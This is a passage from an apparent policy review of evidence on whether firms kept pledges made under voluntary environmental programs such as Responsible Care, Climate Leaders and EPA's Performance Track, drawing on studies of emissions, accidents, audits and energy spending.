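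The fixed-effects models guard against this problem by comparing each firm or plant with itself in other years. They can estimate the code's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period, so the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the code slowed members down, but are more confident that it didn't speed them up.

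King and Lenox also compared how quickly firms made absolute cuts before and after the code began. At the firm level, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. They suggest that the code may have directed public attention to the companies outside it. But 33/50 began at about the same time and the inventory was still new, so the code may have had little to do with the change.

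King and Lenox also caution that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more fully than other firms. Members may also have needed fewer workers for the same output, which would make them look dirtier because the method measures size by number of employees. If members were cleaner than their 1990 scores suggest, they had fewer easy cuts left and would be expected to improve more slowly. The models also explain less than 7 percent of the variation in improvement, partly because a plant's emissions tend to drop suddenly when it installs new equipment and then stay flat for years.

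The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent over the period, so a member that improved slowly by comparison could still have cut its pollution a great deal.

### A larger estimate of harm

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, estimated greater damage. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the code would have. Pollution at all the plants in the data fell by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase equals nearly four years of that decline.

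To deal with self-selection, the study used the fact that a company joins with all its plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuaded Dow to join, its Louisiana plant would also become a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Traits of a company's other plants can therefore help predict membership without directly affecting the plant under study. For the full sample, which includes single-plant companies, the study relied on other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

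An earlier draft shows how much the result depends on such choices. In that draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. Their main estimate was a statistically insignificant increase of about 5 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 2 percent decrease to a 12 percent increase. Only a few variants gave significant increases, of 7 to 9 percent. The published version estimates an increase in pollution intensity of 15.1 percent, about three times the draft's main estimate.

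The New Jersey argument also depends on the assumption that a new process at one plant doesn't make cuts much cheaper at the company's other plants. That assumption is in tension with supporters' claim that the code spreads know-how. The draft's statistical checks found no sign that it failed, but such checks can miss a problem that affects all the predictors in the same way.

According to a footnote in the draft, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, but by only 2.6 percent a year at other plants. The main models, like the plant studies of 33/50, measure proportional change, so a few very dirty plants can change the average a lot without much affecting the models' estimates. In the draft, the code's estimated effect was also less harmful, and sometimes beneficial, at plants that had been dirtier. Members' worst plants may therefore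 have made large cuts while their typical plants did no better than other firms' plants. The worst plants matter most to people breathing the air, so a poor average effect across plants doesn't prove that the code increased total pollution.

The two research teams used different methods, and neither found that membership in Responsible Care reduced emissions on average. There is weaker evidence that membership raised emissions.

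### Accidents at members' plants

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated that the code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a 69.3 percent reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital, which companies must report to the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA.

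Members had more accidents than non-members, so the result depends on estimating how many they would have had without the code. The study predicted membership from the share of a company's toxic emissions that the Clean Air Act classes as hazardous air pollutants. Companies must control these pollutants by law anyway, so the code's pollution clause costs those with a high share little extra, which makes joining for the publicity more worthwhile. The method assumes that this share doesn't directly affect accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran defend this assumption in their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, noting that equipment for burning or absorbing pollutants doesn't prevent a fall or a build-up of pressure.

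The presentation gives the following rates per 100 plants a year. Code-related accidents are those involving a process failure, such as a leak or explosion, or a breach of safety rules that the code also covers.

| Type of accident | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, modeled with the code | Members, modeled without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
| Code-related | 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |
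| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The last column is hard to believe. It implies that without the code, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members did. It also puts code-related accidents at 6.70 and all accidents at 4.31, although the first group is part of the second. With only 304 accidents in the data, the model evidently can't estimate these rates very precisely. The reductions in all accidents and in code-related accidents are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant.

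Finger and Gamper-Rabindran get a more plausible figure from a simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the code. Members' plants had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. The difference is roughly 30 percent of members' actual rate, or about seven accidents a year across some 1,000 plants. At $26 million in property damage per accident, that would save about $180 million a year. Matching can still miss unrecorded differences between plants, but it doesn't depend on the assumption about hazardous air pollutants. The code probably prevented some accidents, but far fewer than the headline estimate suggests.

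### Why accidents might fall when emissions don't

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to costs and benefits. A company can prevent many accidents by getting senior managers to pay attention, and its workers cooperate because their own safety is at stake. Fewer accidents also lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Several of the chemicals on the inventory had no legal limits, so a company could expect little in return for cutting them.

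This contrast fits the earlier rule for when a firm keeps its word. It is also better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated programs, because the same companies made both promises under the same code. But nobody measured what members spent on safety or pollution, and in this account preventing accidents is both cheaper and more profitable than cutting emissions. The contrast therefore can't show whether members neglected emissions because other people bore the harm or because the cuts were expensive.

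Harms to the firm and harms to others also overlap, partly because escaping chemicals are often raw materials that the company paid for. Moffet and colleagues cite a report that Dow's spending on pollution-prevention research in the mid-1980s returned 150 percent. Some insurers also tied premiums to the code. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code* quotes an account of discounts of up to 30 percent on pollution-liability insurance. But the discounts depended on how fully a company had implemented the code, so it could perhaps earn one without reducing its routine emissions.

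Other explanations don't depend on who bears the harm. For example, the industry wrote the code in response to Bhopal, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that plant managers may have put the process-safety rules first for that reason. A manager who cared equally about neighbors and workers might still have started with the hazards that could cause another disaster.

Accidents are also more visible than routine emissions, and they hurt competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Executives thus had good reason to press careless peers about explosions, but less reason to press them about slow solvent releases, even though emissions figures were public. On this view, peer pressure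 enforced the code's safety provisions but not its pollution provisions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, as Innes and Sam found with 33/50, and that some companies may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution. In Canada, people debated publicly whether inspectors should give members lower priority. Environmental groups objected, and they could point to Tioxide, a member that in 1995 received the largest penalty ever imposed under the country's federal environmental law. Lighter scrutiny could explain higher emissions at members' plants, but it would explain the contrast with accidents only if environmental officials relaxed more than safety inspectors did.

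Researchers could separate some of these explanations by dividing emissions into those that waste a valuable material and those that a company can only pay to treat. If private cost matters most, members should have cut the first kind more than similar non-members did, and the second kind by about the same amount. Accidents could provide a similar test, since some injure only workers and others send a toxic cloud over the neighborhood. The studies of the code don't make either comparison.

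### Outside auditors

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the code in 2002 after years of criticism. That year, Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the findings were "a black eye for the chemical industry" and that many members were doing next to nothing. The vice president in charge of the program replied that the council was taking the criticism seriously and had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

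The law also came to require every firm to do much of what members had once volunteered to do. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Members' continued performance of activities that had become mandatory is weak evidence about whether firms keep voluntary promises.

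The main change was compulsory certification by independent auditors, which began in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors visited the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They checked that the company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and tracking progress, but certification didn't require any particular level of emissions.

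Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether the audits affected emissions. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants and found no statistically discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant average effect.

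These results suggest that the lack of checks was not the only reason the code had failed. If a code doesn't set how much companies must cut, an auditor can't report that a company has cut too little. But the comparisons could have missed some benefits. Members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, and any improvements they made in preparation would count toward the period before certification. The 2013 draft also excluded plants that moved into or out of the code, so it couldn't detect any benefit from driving out companies that refused to be audited.

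The draft found hints of a later effect. Members' emissions fell relative to other plants' in 2009 and 2010, several years after the audits began. This may be because management systems take time to produce results. But those years also followed a deep recession, and demand for members' and non-members' products may have recovered at different speeds.

King became more optimistic about the program. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that after initial resistance the industry responded constructively to the research by introducing outside verification and a way to discipline members. King also cites later work, published with Lenox and Terlaak in 2005, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic waste they generated. That work appeared in the year certification began, so it can't show that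 certification succeeded. Having such a system is also only indirect evidence of lower emissions, which Vidovic and colleagues measured directly.

### The industry's case

Supporters of the code argue that comparing members with non-members misses much of what it achieved. Lenox reports that the trade association argued self-regulation could reduce pollution at lower cost than government rules, both to companies and to society. Large companies had expertise that small ones lacked, and the code gave them a reason to share it. According to von Knebel, they set up ways to pass on knowledge so that smaller firms could adopt the code more cheaply. The Canadian association ran workshops on each part of its code and formed regional groups in which companies exchanged advice.

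Some of that knowledge should also have reached companies outside the association, because the American code told members to review the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. If this worked, comparing members with non-members would understate the code's benefits. King and Lenox's finding that non-members improved faster is consistent with this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reply that members, who met regularly to share advice, should still have benefited more than outsiders. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that shared know-how explains the whole result, but both groups may still have benefited.

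In Canada, members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew, and workplace injuries and transport accidents also declined. Moffet and colleagues caution that a new public register, a government program on toxic substances and legal limits on some chemicals contributed to the cuts in emissions. But they report that companies and outside observers, including environmental advocates, agreed that the code helped ensure that all members cut their emissions instead of just a few leaders. This finding rests on testimony, without a comparison group. The Canadian program had also published members' emissions and brought in external verifiers by the mid-1990s, about a decade before certification became compulsory in the United States.

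There is little evidence that American laggards learned from leaders. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 plants by Nash and Howard, who found that the code most influenced firms that already had some kind of environmental program, and that information flowed more easily among these more advanced firms. A trade association survey in 1995 found that 35 percent of the industry's employees didn't know what Responsible Care was.

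## Climate Leaders and other US climate programs: audits, energy bills and share prices

Responsible Care told chemical companies to keep reducing their releases but never set an amount. Climate Leaders, which EPA started in 2002, asked each member to set a numerical emissions target with a deadline and to report every year. That makes it easier to tell whether members kept their promises. The cost of those promises is harder to establish. Most industrial greenhouse gas comes from energy that firms buy, so cutting emissions often saves them money.

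### How Climate Leaders worked

After joining, a company prepared an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and a plan for keeping it accurate. EPA checked both and visited at least one site, preferably the one where errors were most likely, unless the company hired an outside verifier.

The company then negotiated a goal with EPA. *Climate Change* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the rules. A goal had to cover at least all of the company's US operations, run for five to ten years and be markedly better than EPA's forecast for the industry. It also had to start from the most recent year with data, because firms in 33/50 had been able to count cuts they made before that program existed and EPA wanted to prevent this. EPA also checked that companies weren't meeting their goals simply by shrinking or by outsourcing their dirtiest work.

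Joining Climate Leaders was free, according to EPA's *Benefits of Partnership*, and members got technical help. In return for a goal and yearly reports, EPA offered them publicity, including press events, articles in trade publications and speaking slots at conferences (Futran 2011, *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program*).

### The 2006 audit

EPA expected a firm to set its goal within about two years of joining. GAO found that 38 of the 74 members had set one by November 2005. Of the 36 without a goal, 13 had joined in 2002, the program's first year, and 5 in 2003. Most of these 18 were still negotiating, but 6 had not begun because their inventories weren't final.

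EPA caused some of the delay. It didn't finish its reporting guidelines until April 2004, and firms then took about one year to complete an inventory, compared with an overall average of two. Other firms had reasons more directly related to cost. One was in a lawsuit that would probably affect its emissions and didn't want to set a goal until the case was over. Another faced regulation that could make an aggressive goal hard to meet. A firm that expects a goal to be expensive can avoid breaking it by never setting it, so a count of broken promises will miss some of the firms that would find their promises most expensive to keep.

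EPA had no written policy for firms that fell behind. Officials told GAO that they could telephone a slow firm, send it a letter or remove it from the program. They had removed no firms, although one had left because it lacked the resources to continue. They planned to write to two others. They thought working with a firm that was making an honest effort would help the environment more than expelling it. GAO recommended a written policy anyway, and EPA's formal reply didn't address the recommendation.

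The auditors counted completed steps but didn't collect data on the cost of the steps or the emissions cuts, so their findings can't distinguish firms that faced expensive cuts from firms that lacked the staff to do the paperwork.

### Cuts per dollar and cuts in total

Of the 38 firms with goals, 19 promised to reduce their total emissions, 18 promised to reduce their emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output or revenue), and IBM promised both. Cinergy, an electric utility, pledged to cut its total US emissions by 5 percent from 2000 to 2010. The drug company Pfizer pledged to cut its worldwide emissions per dollar of revenue by 35 percent from 2000 to 2007.

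Pfizer's goal sounds seven times as ambitious, but the two percentages measure different things:

total emissions = emissions per dollar × revenue

If a company cuts its emissions per dollar of revenue by 35 percent while its revenue grows by 20 percent, its total emissions fall by 22 percent (0.65 × 1.20 = 0.78). The table shows how each type of goal depends on growth.

| Revenue growth over the period | Change in total emissions if emissions per dollar fall 35% | Cut in emissions per dollar needed to reduce the total by 5% |
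|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 5% |
| 20% | −22% | 21% |
| 40% | −9% | 32% |
| 60% | +4% | 41% |

A company with Pfizer's goal could keep its promise and still emit more than before if its revenue grew by more than about 54 percent. Pfizer actually cut its emissions per dollar by 43 percent, and EPA's *2008 GHG Reduction Goal Achievers* reports that its total emissions fell by 20 percent, which implies that its revenue grew by about 40 percent (0.80 ÷ 0.57 = 1.40). With that much growth, a company with Cinergy's goal would have had to cut its emissions per dollar by 32 percent, nearly as much as Pfizer promised.

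Neither kind of goal is always more demanding. A growing company has to work harder to reduce its total emissions, while a shrinking one may do so without trying. A company with a goal per dollar of revenue can also get closer to it by raising prices, unless it adjusts for inflation. But only 4 of the 19 intensity goals used revenue. The rest used physical measures or production indexes. Miller Brewing, for example, pledged to cut emissions by 18 percent per barrel.

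The percentages are an even poorer guide to cost. According to GAO, Cinergy's power plants emitted about 67 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2000, so a 5 percent cut meant more than 3 million tons a year. The cost of that cut depended on what Cinergy would have burned otherwise and the price of the alternatives, and a published goal doesn't include either figure.

### Conditional promises from trade groups

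The Department of Energy (DOE) ran a parallel program, Climate VISION, for whole industries. By November 2005 its members were 14 industry groups and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. DOE estimated that they accounted for more than 40 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions, while EPA estimated that its first 50 Climate Leaders accounted for at least 8 percent.

Nine of the 14 groups that set a numerical goal attached conditions to it. The American Chemistry Council, which ran Responsible Care, wrote that without government incentives and the removal of barriers it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for its industry to do its share. The railroads' efforts depended on DOE paying for joint research on fuel efficiency. The lime industry's requests included tax changes, easier permits for burning alternative fuels, and assurance that it wouldn't lose market share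 to foreign producers. The main association of electric utilities asked for tax credits for renewable energy and looser rules on upgrading old power plants.

These conditions may indicate which goals were expensive, since an industry that can meet its goal profitably does not need a tax credit. But the groups had nothing to lose by asking, and several of the requests concerned rules that an industry would want to change anyway. The aluminum, magnesium, mining and cement groups attached no conditions, perhaps because their cuts were cheap, or perhaps only because their lobbyists saw less to gain from the letter.

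The conditions also made it harder to say that a group had broken its promise. DOE told GAO that the federal agencies had taken on no obligations in return, so a group that missed its goal could reply that the government had never provided the help it asked for. DOE also had no way to track the groups' progress and no written policy for those that fell behind. By late 2005, only 5 of the 15 groups had reported any emissions data.

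Climate VISION was meant to help reach a national goal, announced by President George W. Bush in 2002, of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 percent by 2012. Government forecasters then expected a 14 percent fall without any new policy. By 2006 they expected a 17 percent fall, largely because energy had become more expensive, so the gap between the forecast and the goal had shrunk from four percentage points to one. They expected total emissions to grow by about 14 percent over the decade. Higher energy prices could therefore account for much of the reduction an industry had promised in 2003.

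### Goals met and goals left open

In GAO's alphabetical list, ten of the early Climate Leaders from 3M to the utility PSEG had goals due by the end of 2007. The table compares those goals with the results in EPA's *Partners* (2009), the agency's membership list for February 2009.

| Member | Promised cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3M | 30% of total, 2002–07 | 60% |
| Advanced Micro Devices | 40% per unit of a manufacturing index, 2002–07 | 53% by 2006 |
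| American Electric Power | 4% of total, 2001–06 | 4% |
| Baxter | 16% per unit of production value, 2000–05 | 27% |
| General Motors | 10% of total, 2000–05 | 23% |
| Hasbro | 30% of total, 2000–07 | 43% |
| IBM | 4% a year for energy, 10% for perfluorocarbons, 2000–05 | 6% a year and 58% |
| Miller Brewing | 18% per barrel, 2001–06 | None listed |
| National Renewable Energy Laboratory | 10% per square foot, 2000–05 | 10% |
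| Pfizer | 35% per dollar of revenue, 2000–07 | 43% |

Nine of the ten met their goals, and seven beat them comfortably. Miller's original pledge was still listed without a result more than two years after its deadline. Miller may have missed its goal, or EPA may not have finished checking the figures.

This is a good record, but the wide margins suggest that many of the goals were easier than EPA had believed. A company that promises to cut its emissions by 30 percent and cuts them by 60 percent probably had reasons largely unrelated to the promise, perhaps including rising energy prices. Pfizer's cuts came from more than 1,000 projects, including better boilers, new lighting and the consolidation of facilities. Many of these would have lowered its energy bills, and a company may consolidate facilities for reasons unrelated to the climate.

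The sample also favors success, because a firm had to join, set a goal and stay in the program to appear with a result. Cinergy, for example, merged with Duke Energy in 2006. EPA's list for 2009 has no entry for Cinergy and describes Duke's goal as "under development," so readers can't tell from the list whether Cinergy's plants made the promised cut.

EPA's *ENERGY STAR and Other Climate Protection Partnerships 2010 Annual Report* (2011) counts 228 goals announced by the end of 2010 and 38 achieved, or about one in six. That share is not a success rate, because members had announced 173 of the goals after 2006 and goals ran for at least five years, so most were not yet due. The report doesn't separate goals that firms had missed from goals that were not yet due.

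On September 15, 2010, EPA told members that it would wind the program down over the following year, with an official end date of September 30, 2011. EPA (2010) explained in its letter that states and nonprofit organizations could now support companies that wanted to set goals, and that new federal rules required emissions reporting. Futran interviewed nine representatives of member companies and four EPA employees, and several suggested that the program was also ended because the Obama administration wanted to look tougher on industry than its predecessor. The letter arrived three weeks before the members' annual meeting, and some members were so angry that they kept their plane tickets to "yell at EPA in person."

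The government ended the program, so its closure is not evidence that any company broke its pledge. A company could still meet its goal without EPA. Bank of America had promised to cut its total US emissions by 9 percent from 2004 to 2009. EPA's *2015 Climate Leadership Award Winners* (2015) credits it with a cut of 18 percent and with a new goal, set after the program ended, of 15 percent worldwide between 2010 and 2015. But Bank of America is listed there because it won an award, so we can't treat it as typical of the other members.

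After the closure, no single body collected every member's progress each year on most of the goals still open in 2010. In the earlier rule for when a firm keeps its word, this lowers q, the chance that outsiders notice a breach. It gave firms with expensive goals more reason to drop them, but it also makes it hard to find out whether they did.

### Energy bills at members' plants

EPA estimated in 2005 that Climate Leaders was reducing US emissions by the equivalent of 8 million metric tons of carbon a year, less than 0.5 percent of the national total. It added up what 35 firms had promised to get that figure, and its officials cautioned that other programs might claim some of the same cuts. Of the 74 members, 60 belonged to at least one other EPA climate program, and IBM belonged to 11. EPA also did not compare members with firms outside the program when it made the estimate.

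Economists have made that comparison for two older programs, Climate Wise and the 1605(b) registry. EPA ran Climate Wise from 1993 until about 2000 and asked industrial firms to estimate their emissions, choose ways to reduce them and report on their progress. The 1605(b) registry, named after a section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, let companies and other organizations report their emissions cuts to DOE. In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) tested whether manufacturers in either program spent less on energy as a result.

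They used confidential records that the US Census Bureau collects from individual factories. They could match 377 of the 671 Climate Wise participants to these records, covering 2,311 plants, and 83 of the registry's 383 participants, covering 1,791 plants. Many of the unmatched participants, such as power companies and city governments, weren't manufacturers.

Members' plants were much larger than the average factory, so a simple comparison would not have isolated the program's effect. The researchers estimated each plant's chance of joining in a given year from its size, energy spending and growth, and in some versions its industry and region. They then paired each plant that joined with the non-member with the closest estimated chance, and compared the changes in their energy bills over the next one, two and three years. For example, if a member's electricity bill grew by 6 percent and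 its partner's by 10 percent, they counted the difference of 4 percentage points as the program's effect.

| Program | Spending on fuel | Spending on electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise | No clear effect | 3–5% higher, but the difference vanished after two years |
| 1605(b) registry | No clear effect | 4–8% lower for at least three years |

Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that neither program changed energy spending by more than 10 percent and that the true effects were probably below 5 percent. The registry's result for electricity is slightly at odds with the second figure, but only 4 of their 72 median estimates exceeded 5 percent. For fuel, 1 of 36 estimates was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce.

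At least two things could explain the surprising increase in electricity spending under Climate Wise. A plant that replaces a gas-fired process with an electric one cuts emissions at its own site but buys more power, which raises emissions at the power station. Growing firms were also more likely to join, and the matching may not have fully allowed for their growth. Most participants in the registry also belonged to other voluntary programs, which may account for some of their electricity savings.

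Matching can miss differences that the census doesn't record, so the researchers also tried a second method based on a plant's distance from the nearest EPA regional office and how many local people belonged to an environmental organization. These barely predicted which plants joined. The significant results for Climate Wise alone ranged from a 76 percent fall in electricity spending to an 82 percent increase, depending on the year plants joined. The researchers sensibly gave this method little weight.

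Energy bills are also an imperfect measure of emissions. A factory that switches from coal to natural gas can emit less carbon dioxide while its energy bill stays the same. Some of the largest cuts in Climate Wise reportedly involved nitrous oxide from chemical plants, which doesn't affect energy bills. When a whole company joined, the study counted all of its plants as participants. Bi and Khanna found that counting plants this way hid most of the effect of 33/50, where only some of a company's plants took part, and it could have hidden an effect of Climate Wise too.

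The study measures savings on energy bills but not what firms spent to achieve them. If a factory pays $1 million for a new boiler that saves $200,000 of fuel a year, its energy bill shows the saving but not the purchase. In terms of the earlier rule, the study measures part of s and none of c. A small effect could mean that members did little because cuts were expensive, or that they had already made the cheap cuts before joining.

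Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih favor a version of the second explanation in *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, their final report to EPA. Energy has a price, so firms had been looking for ways to use less of it long before anyone asked them to. Toxic releases usually had no price, and many firms had ignored them until the 1980s. On this view, a voluntary program can add less for carbon dioxide than it could for the chemicals in 33/50. There was also no practical filter for carbon dioxide, so a firm that wanted to emit less mostly had to use less energy or switch fuels.

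### Selective reporting by electric utilities

Electric utilities reported far more to the 1605(b) registry than manufacturers did. Participants' reported cuts in direct emissions grew from 63 million metric tons in 1994 to 277 million in 2004. These totals are hard to interpret because the registry let participants report on either the whole company or a single project. Participants could also measure a cut against any year from 1987 to 1990, or against their own estimate of what would have happened without the project.

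Suppose a utility's total emissions grow from 50 million to 53 million tons, even though it improves one power station and cuts emissions there by 1 million tons. Under these rules it could truthfully report the 1-million-ton reduction and leave out the overall increase. It could also choose its cheapest project to report, so the registry is little help in estimating what a company-wide cut would have cost.

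Lyon and Kim studied the utilities in the registry in a 2007 paper that Morgenstern and colleagues summarize. Participants tended to be larger than non-participants, with higher and faster-growing emissions. Taking part had no measurable effect on utilities' carbon intensity. Lyon and Kim concluded that participation may have been greenwash, an attempt to look cleaner than one is. The evidence fits that reading, but utilities have to supply more power when their customers demand it. Rapid growth in demand could have raised their emissions and given them more new projects to report, without any plan to mislead.

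Climate Challenge, DOE's program for electric utilities, asked for pledges, so it offers a closer test of whether larger promises led to larger cuts. Morgenstern and colleagues also summarize a study by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), who followed the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997. Joining seemed to have no effect on carbon dioxide emissions. Emissions fell less at the utilities that the researchers' model predicted would pledge the largest cuts.

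We would expect that pattern if ambitious promises were expensive and firms didn't keep them. But the study grouped utilities by the pledges the model predicted, and it covered only three years, while a new power station takes years to build. Welch and colleagues suggest that the program failed because, unlike 33/50, it carried no implied threat of regulation. In terms of the earlier rule, d·L was close to zero, so a utility had little reason to make any cut that didn't pay for itself.

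### Returns on investment and share prices

Companies sometimes put a figure on their savings. EPA's *Basic Information* page for Climate Leaders quotes an IBM vice president who said the company had saved more than $100 million since 1998 by conserving energy. The quote appeared in promotional material and doesn't include what IBM spent to achieve the savings.

Better evidence comes from Green Lights, an EPA program in which firms agreed to install efficient lighting wherever it was profitable. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 1998 study by DeCanio, who calculated that these investments earned an average real return of 45 percent a year. A return that high suggests that firms had not already made all their cheap energy savings. But Green Lights covered only profitable changes, so it can't show how firms treat promises that lose money. DeCanio's figures also don't show how many of the firms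 would have replaced their lights without the program.

Share prices could in principle reflect costs that audits and energy bills miss. When a company announces that it has joined a program, investors revise their estimates of its future profits, and researchers can compare the change in its share price with the market's. The difference would reflect the expected cost of new equipment as well as the expected benefits from energy savings, a better reputation and avoided regulation. A fall relative to the market would suggest that investors expected the promise to cost the company more than it brought in, and that they expected the company to keep it, because an empty promise would cost almost nothing.

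But investors can also learn other things from an announcement, such as that managers expect stricter regulation, so a change in share price can't be attributed to the cost of the promise alone. Futran cites 1996 research that linked strong environmental management to better stock market performance. That research predates Climate Leaders and concerns the quality of environmental management, so it doesn't show whether investors expected a promise to cut greenhouse gases to be expensive to keep.

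## Records of individual commitments: which were met, missed or dropped

The claim that firms keep cheap promises and drop costly ones is about individual promises, but audits, energy bills and share prices mostly measure a whole company or program. Testing the claim directly requires a list of promises, the outcome of each and some measure of its cost. Several programs provide the list and a few provide outcomes. Almost nobody recorded the costs, so researchers have to infer them from the kind of promise, its size or the industry that made it.

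The US ski industry's list of commitments was itself vague. Its trade association founded Sustainable Slopes in 2000 as a charter of good environmental practice. High Country News' *Ski areas' green image not backed by action* reports that 177 resorts had joined when two public policy scholars, Peter deLeon and Jorge Rivera, found that the charter had no outside oversight, specific performance standards or penalties. Steins (2004), in *Does Voluntary Environmentalism Work?*, describes a study in which many western ski areas weren't following guidelines they had endorsed. A resort could cut its energy use and bills, ignore any guideline that cost money, and still use the program's logo. By 2005 the association was considering separate tiers to recognize stronger performers, according to Ski Area Management's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes*.

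### Performance Track: half the goals met

Each facility in EPA's Performance Track chose two to four numerical environmental goals that went beyond its legal duties, had three years to reach them and reported its progress every year. EPA's Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 40 members for *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007). Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only 2 had met all their goals.

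That figure makes the members look less reliable than they were. The 30 facilities had set 118 goals, about four each, and met half of them. If each goal had an even chance of being met, a facility with four goals would meet them all one time in 16, and about 2 of the 30 facilities would have a perfect record. Even if members had met 80 percent of their goals, only about 41 percent of facilities would have met all four. The other 28 facilities most commonly met half of their goals, which is also the most likely result with even chances. So most members met some goals and missed others, and the misses were not concentrated among a few negligent members.

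EPA replied that these were "stretch" goals, which it had encouraged members to set high enough that they might miss them. The 40 sampled facilities had improved on their starting points by 16 percent on average, but results ranged from a 57 percent decline to a 100 percent improvement, and five facilities were doing worse than when they joined. EPA's reply reasonably explains what it wanted from the program, but the public saw a list of promises and had no way to know that members would miss half of them.

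EPA's *Members' Progress Toward Goals* compares members' combined results with their combined goals for 16 environmental measures. Members beat their goals on ten. They fell short on land and habitat, non-toxic discharges to water, hazardous waste and materials use. Toxic discharges to water and coarse particles in the air increased instead of falling, largely because of a few big facilities.

Cost could explain part of this pattern, since toxic discharges and particles are usually expensive to cut. But members also fell short on using less material, which usually saves money. The results for hazardous waste depend on which members one counts. Among those that finished their three years in 2005, the combined cut in hazardous waste was 135 percent of the goal, compared with 105 percent for energy and 96 percent for water.

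Combined results can also hide most of the misses. Suppose one large plant promises to cut 100 tons of waste and cuts 200, while nine small plants each promise to cut 10 tons and cut nothing. Together they achieve 105 percent of their combined goal, although nine of the ten break their promises. Performance Track had a similar pattern. Across seven common kinds of goals that EPA examined, members came close to their combined targets, but on average 46 percent of the facilities that had set such a goal missed it.

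### What members chose to promise

The auditors' list of what the sampled facilities promised shows more about cost than the list of misses does. Of the 245 commitments, 144 concerned waste, energy or water. Facilities pay for all three, so cutting them lowers their bills. Only 21 concerned toxic air pollutants, volatile organic compounds, nitrogen oxides or sulfur oxides, and none concerned particles.

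Members may therefore have avoided the most expensive promises when they chose their goals. The imbalance could also have other causes. Some members had little air pollution to cut, and the law already limited many air pollutants, so going further than the law on energy or water may have been simpler. Either way, the audit mostly covers promises of a kind that can pay for themselves, and members still missed half of their goals. If firms simply kept cheap promises, members should have missed fewer, unless the stretch goals were so ambitious that even saving energy had become expensive.

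Missing a goal also had few consequences. Under the program's guide, a missed goal was not grounds for removal. By January 2007 EPA had asked 45 facilities to leave, 20 because they hadn't submitted reports and 25 because their environmental management systems fell short. A member thus risked more by not reporting than by reporting a missed goal, which may be why auditors could find so many missed goals.

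The sample probably overstates how often firms kept their promises, because the auditors drew it from current members. EPA had accepted 590 facilities by January 2007, and 173 of them were no longer active. Of those, 110 had left voluntarily or had not applied to renew, for reasons that included new management and too little benefit from membership. Some may have left because they expected to miss their goals. Members also reported the figures themselves, and EPA didn't verify them.

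A facility could miss its goals and still be cleaner than its competitors. Of the 27 sampled facilities that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than the average for their industry in 2003. But a few very dirty plants can pull up an industry's average, so most plants may be below it. Coglianese and Nash (2014) concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that nobody could show that members were top performers, and that members stood out most for their readiness to engage with government and community groups. EPA closed the program early in the Obama administration.

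### Climate targets due in 2020

Corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample. Many companies report their targets and progress each year to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects this data for investors. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) uses these reports to follow 1,041 firms with targets due in 2020. The targets covered at least 80 percent of a firm's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy, ran for more than three years, and called for an average cut of about 24 percent.

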